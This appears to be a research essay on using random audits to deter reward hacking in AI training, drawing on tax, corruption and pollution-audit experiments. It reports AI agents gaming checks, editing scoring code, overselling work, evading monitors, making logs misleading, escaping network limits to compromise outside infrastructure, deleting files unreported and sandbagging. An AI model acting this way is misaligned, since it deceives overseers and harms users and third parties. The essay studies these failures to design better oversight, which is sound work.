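Developers can also drop flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. Suppose a group of 16 contains four correct solutions, four hacks and eight failures, and the monitor flags all four hacks. A penalty of 3 reduces each hack's reward to 0.5, which is 0.75 below the group's average, so training pushes the policy away from hacking. If developers filter out the hacks instead, the hacks contribute nothing to the update. Filtering does less harm to honest work, because a false alarm removes a correct solution from the update but doesn't push the policy away from it. Filtering also gives the policy less information about what the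 monitor detects.

Filtering stopped policies from learning to hide hacks from probes by changing their internal activations. Policies still hacked, because the probes had missed some hacks from the start and these passed through the filter. Wong and colleagues found no benefit from filtering with language-model judges.

They also varied the size of the penalty. A penalty of half the reward for a correct solution did nothing to stop hacking, and the policies learned to hack without needing to evade the monitor. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more effectively but could ruin the policy. When the penalty was twice the reward and rose with the monitor's suspicion, 40% of runs degenerated into policies that returned only incorrect responses, because the reward depended more on satisfying the monitor than on solving problems.

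### A test with an exact answer

Researchers often can't tell how much harm a mistaken check does, because they have no exact measure of the truth to compare it with. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a task that has one. A program decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A four-billion-parameter model then has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, the researchers could compute exactly which citations were right. They trained the model against various flawed checks and also scored every response with the exact one.

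The starting policy had a true score of 0.731. These were the scores after 150 steps on programs that the policy had not seen in training, with two values where the researchers ran the training twice:

| Check used in training | True score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards citing enough features and ignores extra ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.821 |
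| Misreads each feature at random, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Looks only at whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Uses a program with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the citations | 0.865 |

The check that ignored extra features overrated responses on average. The policy learned to pad its answers, and late in training it cited eight features where three were enough. The flawed check gave this policy a score of 0.940, while its true score was 0.667.

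Random mistakes did similar damage at 15%. With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one leads to at least one error in about 80% of responses, so this result does not necessarily contradict the tolerance that Plesner and colleagues found. The check with random mistakes underrated the policy, so developers would at least have seen a disappointing score, whereas the optimistic check would have shown them near-perfect scores.

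Some inaccurate checks did no measurable harm. The program with the missing rule gave scores that were too low, but it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and ranking matters most to an algorithm that compares responses within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring, before training, how often a check scores the worse of two responses higher. The optimistic check did so 21% of the time. At the same rate of these errors, optimistic checks did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

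The size of that damage did not replicate. The optimistic check lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original runs but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with a second implementation. The score fell in all ten, and the drop was clearly different from zero in seven. None of the researchers' planned tests explained the gap between the two implementations. The results support the direction of the effect but don't give a number a developer could use to set an audit rate.

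### How often an exact check has to step in

An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, comes closer to testing an audit rate for this problem. The researchers trained models on arithmetic using a check with a planted flaw, such as accepting any response that contained a certain keyword. One keyword reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another, an opening word, left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half of the time, the policy did not exploit it, because doing so no longer earned enough reward.

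The team also tried an exact check on some training steps. With checks on one step in ten, policies that would otherwise have got stuck recovered, although they learned more slowly. Preventing the collapse required checking every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

More audits by the same flawed auditor can make up for its random mistakes, but not for mistakes that a policy has learned to exploit.

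Developers also need to keep measuring the detection probability as the policy changes. In another of Wong and colleagues' tasks, the policy wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. A probe caught 68% of hacks in the data used to prepare it, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training. For the coding agent in the running example, with a fine of 3 and no false alarms, the same decline would raise the required audit rate from 15% to 33%.

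## Experiments on taxpayers, officials and human auditors

In experiments since the 1990s, governments and economists have sent warnings or auditors to randomly chosen people and compared them with similar people who received neither. People can respond to an audit that hasn't happened yet, which a policy in training usually cannot. But several results depend less on psychology than on who holds the evidence and who pays the auditor, and AI developers face both questions too.

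### Announcing a certain audit

In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 taxpayers that it would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file (Coleman, 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*). The department added that it might go back to earlier years if it found irregularities. It then compared changes in these taxpayers' reported income and tax with changes in a control group that received no letter.

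Low- and middle-income taxpayers (below $100,000) reported more income and paid more tax after the letter. The increases were generally larger among people who had business income and paid estimated tax, since employers had not withheld tax from much of their income. The most responsive small groups reported up to $8,000 more income and paid up to $700 more state tax. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, interpret the increase as a sign that these people had been evading tax.

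High earners responded differently. Coleman describes a mixed reaction with only a slight net effect on the tax they paid. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, found that their reported income fell sharply compared with the control group. In Becker's theory, making an audit certain should never encourage evasion.

Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that wealthy taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. Suppose an auditor thinks a taxpayer earned $220,000, and the two sides usually settle halfway between that figure and the one on the return. Someone who reports $200,000 ends up at $210,000, while someone who reports $180,000 ends up at $200,000. Normally a low figure might also attract an audit, but taxpayers who received the letter already expected one, so they no longer had that reason for caution. This explanation is a conjecture, and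 high earners' incomes vary so much from year to year that a few unusual returns can move a group's average.

The letter combined several threats, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the audit probability. Some recipients may have worried more about their old returns than about the new one. In February, a newspaper reported on the letters under the headline "Many upset over letter hinting audit", and Coleman thinks this coverage may have made the threat more credible. Because every letter said that an examination was certain, the results don't show how taxpayers would have responded to a 10% or 50% chance of one.

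The department tested appeals to conscience on a much larger scale. About 20,000 taxpayers received a letter explaining what their taxes paid for, and another 20,000 received one saying that most people pay what they owe. Only the second letter had a positive effect, and it was modest. Coleman notes that some recipients may have taken these letters as a hint of an audit, so even this result isn't clear evidence of moral motivation. An offer of extra telephone help to 3,448 people had no net effect on reported income or tax.

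### Why people evade less than the audit rate suggests

By the early 2000s the United States was auditing well under 1% of individual tax returns. In Yitzhaki's model of the taxpayer's choice, if evaders who are caught owe twice the tax they evaded, evasion pays on average at any audit rate below 50%. A risk-neutral taxpayer should therefore have hidden all their income. Yet one of the Minnesota letters cited federal audits showing that people who filed returns voluntarily paid 93% of the income tax they owed.

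People might comply because they overestimate the chance of an audit, dislike risk or think that evasion is wrong. The economists' main reply is that the chance of being caught is much higher than the audit rate, because employers and banks report many payments directly to the tax authority, which can compare their figures with the taxpayer's return without an audit.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, tested this reply in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, threatening either a certain audit or a 50% chance of one.

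The first round of audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Third parties reported most income, so overall evasion was modest. The earlier audits and the threatening letters affected only self-reported income.

This can look like honesty. Suppose a taxpayer earns 95 in wages and 5 in cash, and the authority catches 98% of hidden wages by comparing records but only 1% of hidden cash. With the penalty above, on average, hiding wages loses money and hiding cash makes money. A purely calculating taxpayer will therefore declare all the wages and none of the cash. The compliance rate is then 95%, although the authority audits just one return in a hundred.

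Kleven and colleagues conclude that the standard model of rational evasion can explain their results once it distinguishes between the two kinds of income. They also found that higher marginal tax rates slightly increased evasion, as critics of Yitzhaki's result had expected. The findings do not rule out moral motives. A scrupulous taxpayer and a calculating one would both declare their wages, so researchers can tell them apart only by their self-reported income. Measured evasion is a lower limit because it excludes whatever the auditors missed.

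In the Danish experiment, the authority assigned audits and threatening letters independently, so the researchers could separate the effect of experiencing an audit from the effect of only being threatened with one. In Minnesota, everyone in the audit group received the same threat, and the department measured their response before it knew the results of its examinations.

### Audit rates, fines and the memory of an audit

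In a typical laboratory experiment, participants receive some money and decide how much of it to declare for tax. The experimenter audits declarations at random and fines those who underreported. The experimenter can change the audit rate and the fine separately, which a tax authority rarely can. In an early experiment, published in 1978, Friedland, Maital and Rutenberg found that large fines deterred a small group of students better than frequent audits did. Later experiments generally found that higher audit rates and higher fines both improve compliance slightly.

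Becker's theory predicts the 1978 result for people who dislike risk. Wang and colleagues found the opposite in AI training, where frequent mild audits did better, partly because rare large fines made the policy updates erratic. A student who reads about a large fine can react to it before anyone pays it.

In laboratory experiments, people often comply less immediately after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no shell would land in the same place twice. If the experimenter draws audits independently, it is a mistake to believe that another audit is less likely after a recent one, because the probability stays the same.

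*Tax compliance after an audit* (2022) considers why real taxpayers might behave differently from participants in experiments. Taxpayers may think they can influence their audit risk by declaring more, whereas in the usual experiment the risk is an abstract number that participants cannot change. Participants may then fall back on a mistaken rule of thumb. The measurements also make audits look less effective than they are, because someone who already declares everything cannot declare more after an audit, and someone who declares nothing cannot declare less after escaping one.

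How much an audit finds may matter more than whether it happens. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that an audit detected. Participants complied more after an effective audit and less after an ineffective one, presumably because they had learned that they could get away with evasion. Those who had been relatively compliant before the audit reacted most strongly. A tax authority that sends out poorly trained auditors could therefore get less compliance from the people it audits than if it had not audited them.

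Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2024) compared audits with warnings in a field experiment on taxpayers who had claimed large deductions. They randomly assigned some to an audit by correspondence and sent others a letter encouraging them to reconsider their claims. Both groups claimed less that year and the next. An audit reduced deductions five times as much as a letter but also cost about five times as much, so the two methods were about equally cost-effective. The reduction in the second year suggests that the audits changed behaviour as well as correcting individual returns, and there was no sign of a bomb-crater effect large enough to cancel that change.

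### Officials who know that an audit is coming

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested audits on officials building roads in 608 villages in East and Central Java, Indonesia. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects, but in randomly selected villages they announced that they would check every project. To measure theft, Olken compared what officials said they had spent on each finished road with independent engineers' estimates of what it should have cost.

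The certain audits reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to 19%. Olken calculates that this more than justified their cost. But about a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for even when officials knew an audit was coming. An audit finds only what its methods can detect, and officials may not have expected serious punishment for what it found. The experiment changed only the audit probability, so it cannot show how much a better audit or a heavier penalty would have added.

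Officials in villages that were certain to be audited also gave more of the project jobs to their own relatives. Auditors checking invoices and materials can easily miss favouritism in hiring. This resembles a coding agent switching from overwriting test files to a subtler trick, except that favouritism probably cost the villages less than the theft it replaced.

Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials. Because materials made up three-quarters of the cost, the invitations made little difference overall. Villagers had good reason to complain about their own unpaid wages, but less reason to check the quantity of gravel, since everyone else would have benefited as much as the person who checked.

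Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption*, dividing the villages by whether they also faced an audit. Inviting villagers substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but the effect disappeared in audited villages. They argue that people make less effort to watch officials when a credible auditor is already doing so. If they are right, two forms of oversight that work separately may add little to each other, and the estimated effect of an audit depends on which other checks it displaces.

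### Auditors paid by the firms they inspect

Auditors were treated as reliable in the road experiment, but they were the main problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to submit an annual report by a certified private auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that gave about half of 473 factories a reformed audit system.

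The original system had strong safeguards in its rules, but almost nobody checked the readings. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

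Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. When independent engineers measured the same factories, only 19% of their readings fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings.

The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
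- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, so the factory had no control over the payment.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

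Near the end of the experiment, the researchers arranged re-checks under both systems and compared them with the auditors' reports. These are the approximate results for all pollutants together:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

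The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The same figures give a rough idea of the detection probability *d*. Under the old system, re-checks put 44% of readings above the limit and auditors reported about 16%, or roughly a third as many. Under the reformed system, auditors reported about 86% as many as the re-checks did. If those were the detection probabilities for the coding agent, with a fine of 3 and no false alarms, the required audit rate would fall from 29% to 12%. (The comparison is only approximate, because false alarms can offset missed violations in the totals.)

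Better reports also led to cleaner factories. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. Capping a few extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues present evidence that those readings were genuine.

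The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the fall in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which often stayed above the limit. These factories had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment, but the auditors' false reports had weakened the threat of penalties.

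### What the Gujarat experiment could separate

Every factory under the reformed system received all four parts, so the experiment cannot show which one was responsible. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A fixed fee does little if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor, and randomly assigned auditors still need a fee high enough to pay for honest measurements. Re-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to please the factories that might hire them again.

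The design rules out the explanation that the reform merely attracted more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 in the second year), and these firms were less likely to report compliance at the factories where the reform applied. A firm's character or general prosperity cannot explain this difference, because neither varied between the factories it audited.

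The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed factories fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors generally reported too little pollution, so the jump probably means they became more accurate. But they also received new factory assignments at the same time, and this comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the two changes.

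The other evidence comes from re-checks at factories under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect them. Auditors who had recently had a report from one of these factories re-checked became more accurate at such factories. At the reformed factories, where re-checks had been routine for nearly two years, another one made no difference. This fits the idea that a re-check works mainly by changing how likely auditors think another one is, though Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

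Duflo and colleagues also relate their re-checks to David Rahman's proposal to plant violations for a monitor to find. The Gujarat experiment did not need planted violations, because pollution naturally varied and many factories exceeded the limit. Developers cannot rely on having enough real violations to test a monitor once a coding agent has nearly stopped tampering.

### Which results apply to a trained model

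Most of these experiments changed people's behavior by changing what they believed. The Minnesota taxpayers changed their returns before the department examined any, and a letter in the study by Kotsadam and colleagues cost a fifth as much as an audit. Developers cannot normally use such letters during training. The nearest equivalent is a notice in the prompt, which had mixed effects in the experiments by Ghosh and by Ozer and Nti.

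People also dislike audits for reasons unrelated to the fine. They have to find old receipts, explain themselves to an official and perhaps worry for months, even if they have done nothing wrong. These burdens strengthen deterrence, but the formula for the coding agent leaves them out, so developers can't take an audit rate that works for taxpayers and apply it to training. A policy also doesn't show the bomb-crater effect in the human sense. If an audit lowers the reward for tampering, the next update makes tampering less likely, whatever happened to the previous attempt.

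The evidence on moral appeals is harder to apply to AI training. Telling Minnesotans that most people pay their taxes had only a modest effect, while plain instructions nearly eliminated hacking in the same experiments with prompts. But the tests in those experiments conflicted with the specification, so besides appealing to a norm, the instructions also made clear which one the model should follow. A taxpayer who hides cash usually knows what the form requires.

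Repeated dealings matter less for an AI auditor than for a private firm, because a model that grades code does not need to be hired again. But developers can still select a lenient auditor without intending to, much as the Gujarat factories did. For example, a team might try five auditor models and keep the one that rejects the fewest passes, because the training runs it audits look best. Someone outside the team could assign the auditor instead, and independent reviewers could re-check a random share of its verdicts. Human reviewers also need enough time and pay to do each audit properly.

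The behavior of the Minnesota high earners suggests another precaution. If audits start from the agent's own account of its work and deduct credit only for faults the auditor can prove, the agent has reason to treat that account as an opening offer and exaggerate. Auditors can avoid this by determining what the agent accomplished before they read its account.

Third-party reporting carries over to AI training most directly, because it relies on evidence rather than the cheater's state of mind. The computer system that runs a coding agent can record every file change in a log the agent cannot edit, then compare the test files before and after each attempt. If this comparison catches 95% of overwritten tests and the fine is 3, overwriting earns an average of −2.8 even if developers never run an expensive audit.

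The comparison doesn't detect code that passes the tests without solving the problem, or a research report that describes an experiment the agent never ran. These cases are like the Danish taxpayers' self-reported income, and developers would get more from their expensive audits by concentrating on such cases.

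## Observations of AI agents at work, and how to read a sample of audits

Developers can also use random audits to estimate how many of the unchecked passes are false. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of audits and how much falsification the auditor can recognise. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents misreport their work and how often AI auditors notice.

### What a clean sample shows

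Let *q* be the hacked share, the fraction of reported passes that are false. If developers audit *n* passes at random, the chance that they catch at least one false pass is

1 − (1 − q·d)^n

Suppose 1% of passes are false and the auditor recognises every one it checks. Then 100 audits have a 63% chance of catching a false pass, and 300 audits have a 95% chance. Developers who find no false passes in 300 audits can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of passes are false. After *n* audits with no false passes, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such audits.

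If the auditor misses some tampering, a clean sample limits only the product *q*·*d*, and the hacked share itself could be much higher:

| Detection probability *d* | Upper limit on the hacked share after 300 clean audits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 20% |
| 0 | none |

Developers can bring the limit back to 1% by auditing 1,200 passes if the detection probability is 0.25, but no number of audits helps if it is zero. For example, an auditor that only compares test files before and after each attempt could clear 300 passes in a row even if every one came from code written to fool the tests.

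A clean sample also goes out of date. In a training run as large as DeepSeek-R1's, auditing 1% of passes would produce about five audits per step, so developers would need about 60 steps to collect 300. Hacking can spread in far fewer steps, as it did in one of Li and colleagues' runs.

### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

When auditors do condemn some passes, the condemned share *c* contains both real hacks and false alarms:

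c = q·d + (1 − q)·f

Solving for the hacked share gives

q = (c − f)/(d − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Suppose the coding agent's auditor flags 7% of the passes it checks, catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. The share of passes that are hacked is then about 2.4%, a third of the raw figure. That estimate rises to 4.6% if the false alarm rate is 3%, and falls to zero if it is 7%.

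Developers therefore need good measurements of both error rates. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured them for a detector that looks for agents that submit a correct value without doing the work that would produce it. The researchers inserted the correct value into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector then flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing accounted for the value, and 2 of 45 in which code that the agent ran had written it. This suggests a detection probability of about 95% and a false alarm rate of about 4%.

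At these rates, about 4 of the 14 runs that the detector flagged, out of 97 by Anthropic's Sonnet model, would be false alarms. But the researchers checked all 14 by hand and agreed with the detector each time. The test included only 45 legitimate runs, so the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%, and correcting for it can easily subtract too much.

Some runs never get a verdict. For a Gemini model, the detector flagged 25 of 97 runs and gave no verdict on 28. Even if every verdict was right, the true share of runs that should be flagged could be anywhere from 26% to 55%. Leaving out the undecided runs gives 36%, which is a fair estimate only if those runs resemble the rest.

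Detection rates can also vary between agents. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, an execution audit missed 38 of 505 hacks (7.5%) overall, but 6 of GLM-5.2's 22 (27%) and 8 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 31 (26%). The researchers also gave a panel of reviewers 40 runs that the audit had cleared, as examples of honest work. The panel judged two of them to be hacks, and both were. If the researchers had trusted the audit's labels, they would have counted these two correct verdicts as false alarms. The panel cleared the other 38 runs, which is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 9.1%.

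### How often agents misreport their work

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) used an AI judge to read about 8,600 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. The judge looked for overselling, which means making work seem more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, which means weakening review or monitoring without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences.

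In one severe case, an agent had to ask its user a series of planning questions, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up an answer each time and saved it as the user's decision.

| Severe cases | Public SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

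The headline rate of about 2% for each behaviour thus comes only from the public sessions. Over both sets, each rate is about 1%.

Transluce's own sessions are also evidence that the judge rarely raised false alarms there. If it had wrongly flagged even 1% of the honest sessions for severe monitor evasion, it would have reported about 37 cases instead of almost none. False alarms can explain the public figures only if something about the public sessions made the judge err much more often.

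Missed cases are harder to rule out. Transluce had a second AI model argue against every severe verdict, which can remove false alarms but cannot find cases the judge overlooked. The rates also come from finished models working for users, and they could change quickly in training.

When the measurement is a program, researchers can run a clean copy of it and compare the results. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents three machine-learning tasks, such as predicting credit risk, and let them edit the program that calculated their score. The agents edited it in half of the episodes without being told to. When the researchers took the score from a clean copy instead, no edit could inflate it. Checking every episode this way raised median running time by a modest 25–31%.

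The 50% rate may generalize poorly to other agents. Both language models in the experiment, TinyLlama and a Qwen model, were small, and both had the same rate. Each ran equally often under two agent designs, so one design may have edited the program every time and the other never. The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control episodes, which puts the false alarm rate below about 0.3%. But the control agent changed no files, so those episodes don't show how the detectors would treat honest edits.

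Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a comparison that the AI safety firm Gray Swan released in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

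Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than falsifying a measurement. One agent, asked to free space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

A comparison of models at one date cannot show that cheating is falling. That would require running the same scenarios on successive models from the same developer. The number of scenarios also limits precision, even though Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If the repeats always came out the same, a model that never cheated in 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of similar ones.

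Results from different studies are also hard to compare, because the choice of tasks can affect the hacking rate as much as the choice of model. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hacking rates for 13 earlier models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.6 hacked 97% of the tasks in Ozer and Nti's experiment, where the tests contradicted the specification.

### AI auditors and the human review they require

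Early searches for cheating often started from suspicious scores. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR first inspected runs with unusually high scores. It then examined every run in the three groups of tasks where this had exposed cheating, and found many more attempts, because many had failed and so had not raised the score. Auditing only high-scoring runs therefore understates how often an agent tries to cheat.

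METR (2025) later published MALT, a collection of 10,919 records of agents' work, for use in testing AI auditors. The best auditors caught 80–90% of the misconduct while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs. METR warns that the share of bad runs in MALT is not an estimate of how common such runs are, because its staff searched for suspicious runs and instructed some models to misbehave.

Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 with newer auditors. At the same false alarm rate of 5%, the best caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Most of the sandbagging was staged. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the audits.

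OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report that appears to describe this study, says that auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking and gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. With a false alarm rate of 5%, this ratio would arise if about 3.3% of the records contained hacks. When hacks are rarer, false alarms make up more of the flags. The following table assumes 100,000 records, a detection probability of 98%, a false alarm rate of 5%, and ten minutes of human review per flag:

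| Records with hacks | Real catches | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,600 | 4,000 | 83% | 3,933 |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% | 1,143 |
| 0.2% | 196 | 4,990 | 4% | 864 |

As agents become more honest, the number of flags to review levels off at about 5,000, and reviewers find almost nothing in them. Auditing a random tenth of the records would cut the reviewers' work to a tenth.

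The same auditor would be adequate for deterrence. In the running example, with a fine of 3, it would need to check about 10.5% of passes, compared with 10% for a perfect auditor. But if 2% of passes were hacks and developers fined every flagged pass without human review, 71% of the fines would fall on honest work.

Reviewers can estimate how common hacking is by reading only a sample of the flagged records. In the 2% example, they could read 300 of the 6,860 flagged records at random, find that about 29% are real hacks, and estimate that the auditor caught about 2,000. They would still have to sample the 93,140 unflagged records to learn what the auditor missed. If they read 300 of those and found no hacks, as many as 930 could remain among the rest. Hall and Thompson likewise conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not yet reliable enough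 where nearly every case must be caught.

An auditor can also confuse cheating with incompetence. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compared three AI monitors and found that a more capable one was better at telling reward hacking from honest failure. Developers largely avoid this problem if they audit only reported passes rather than every record.

Training an auditor can create false alarms too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. When the reward depended on how alarming the findings looked, or on finding a planted behaviour, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model was more robust. The auditors also raised too many false alarms unless their training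 included models with nothing to hide. With such models in half of the training, the score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%.

### Audits across many training tasks

Large training runs mix many kinds of task, each with its own shortcuts. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments, each a set of tasks with its own tools and scoring. The researchers audited the training for reward hacks and made the environments harder to exploit. The paper describes hacks that include using leaked reference answers, using lookup tables, and giving constant answers that earned a minimum score.

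With so many environments, a simple random sample can miss a serious problem. Suppose each environment contributes the same number of passes, and every pass in one of them is a hack. That environment accounts for 0.7% of all passes, so 300 random audits have a 13% chance of missing it. Auditing two random passes in each environment takes 294 audits and is certain to find it if the audits are always right. To establish that the rate is below 1% in each environment separately, we would need about 44,000 audits, none of which found a hack.

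Fines are also harder to target in this kind of training, because all the agents in a team receive the same reward. If auditors catch one agent cheating and fine the team, the update pushes the shared model away from the honest teammates' work as well.

Developers also cannot rely on those teammates to report what the audits miss. In safety tests, Zarov and colleagues' agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but in two of three scenarios they reported to human overseers less often as training went on. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they did not test that explanation.

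### Agents that expected a check

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, as Gans and Holden summarise it, the agents had to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the secret answers they found by doing so. Many had already obtained the answers in unauthorised ways, but the published description of the test led them to expect a check on how they had found them. They kept attacking other systems to defeat this check, which OpenAI's grader did not actually perform.

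Most of the Minnesota taxpayers declared more income when told they would be audited, but these agents tried to get around an audit they had only imagined. OpenAI could have removed that motive by telling the agents exactly what the grader checked, but the agents would then have known that nobody was checking how they got the answers. Judging by Gans and Holden's model, a better remedy would be to keep evidence where agents cannot alter it and give them credit for stopping.

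An independent investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood found that agents searched for access credentials largely to learn how the scorer worked. Some also developed ways to make the record of their commands misleading, so an auditor who relied on that record could have missed what they did.

According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI services for the investigation, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had created. That is about $300 per transcript, so 300 audits this thorough would cost about $90,000. Even so, the investigators found that one of their AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An auditor that does this will tend to miss misconduct that the agent has explained away.

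### When other agents see the cheat

An audit normally affects the agent that cheated, but when agents share their work, others may learn from the cheat even if the auditor rejects it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass every test. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report the problem if they could not complete the task.

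Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats then cheated too.

One likely reason is that the rejected code still showed other agents how to pass the faulty test. The approval also encouraged copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised. In Becker's theory, news of a punishment should discourage others, but here it also showed them how to cheat.

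An honest teammate's warning worked better if it came before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already labeled as accepted in the shared record. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

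The experiments used finished models, so they don't show whether seeing a cheat during training would have a lasting effect. Most used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating that spreads also makes a sample of audits less informative. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If developers audit ten agents in each of 30 teams, and teammates always behave alike, 300 clean audits provide no more information than 30. The upper limit on the hacked share then rises from 1% to about 10%. Auditing one agent in each of 300 teams avoids this problem with the same number of audits.
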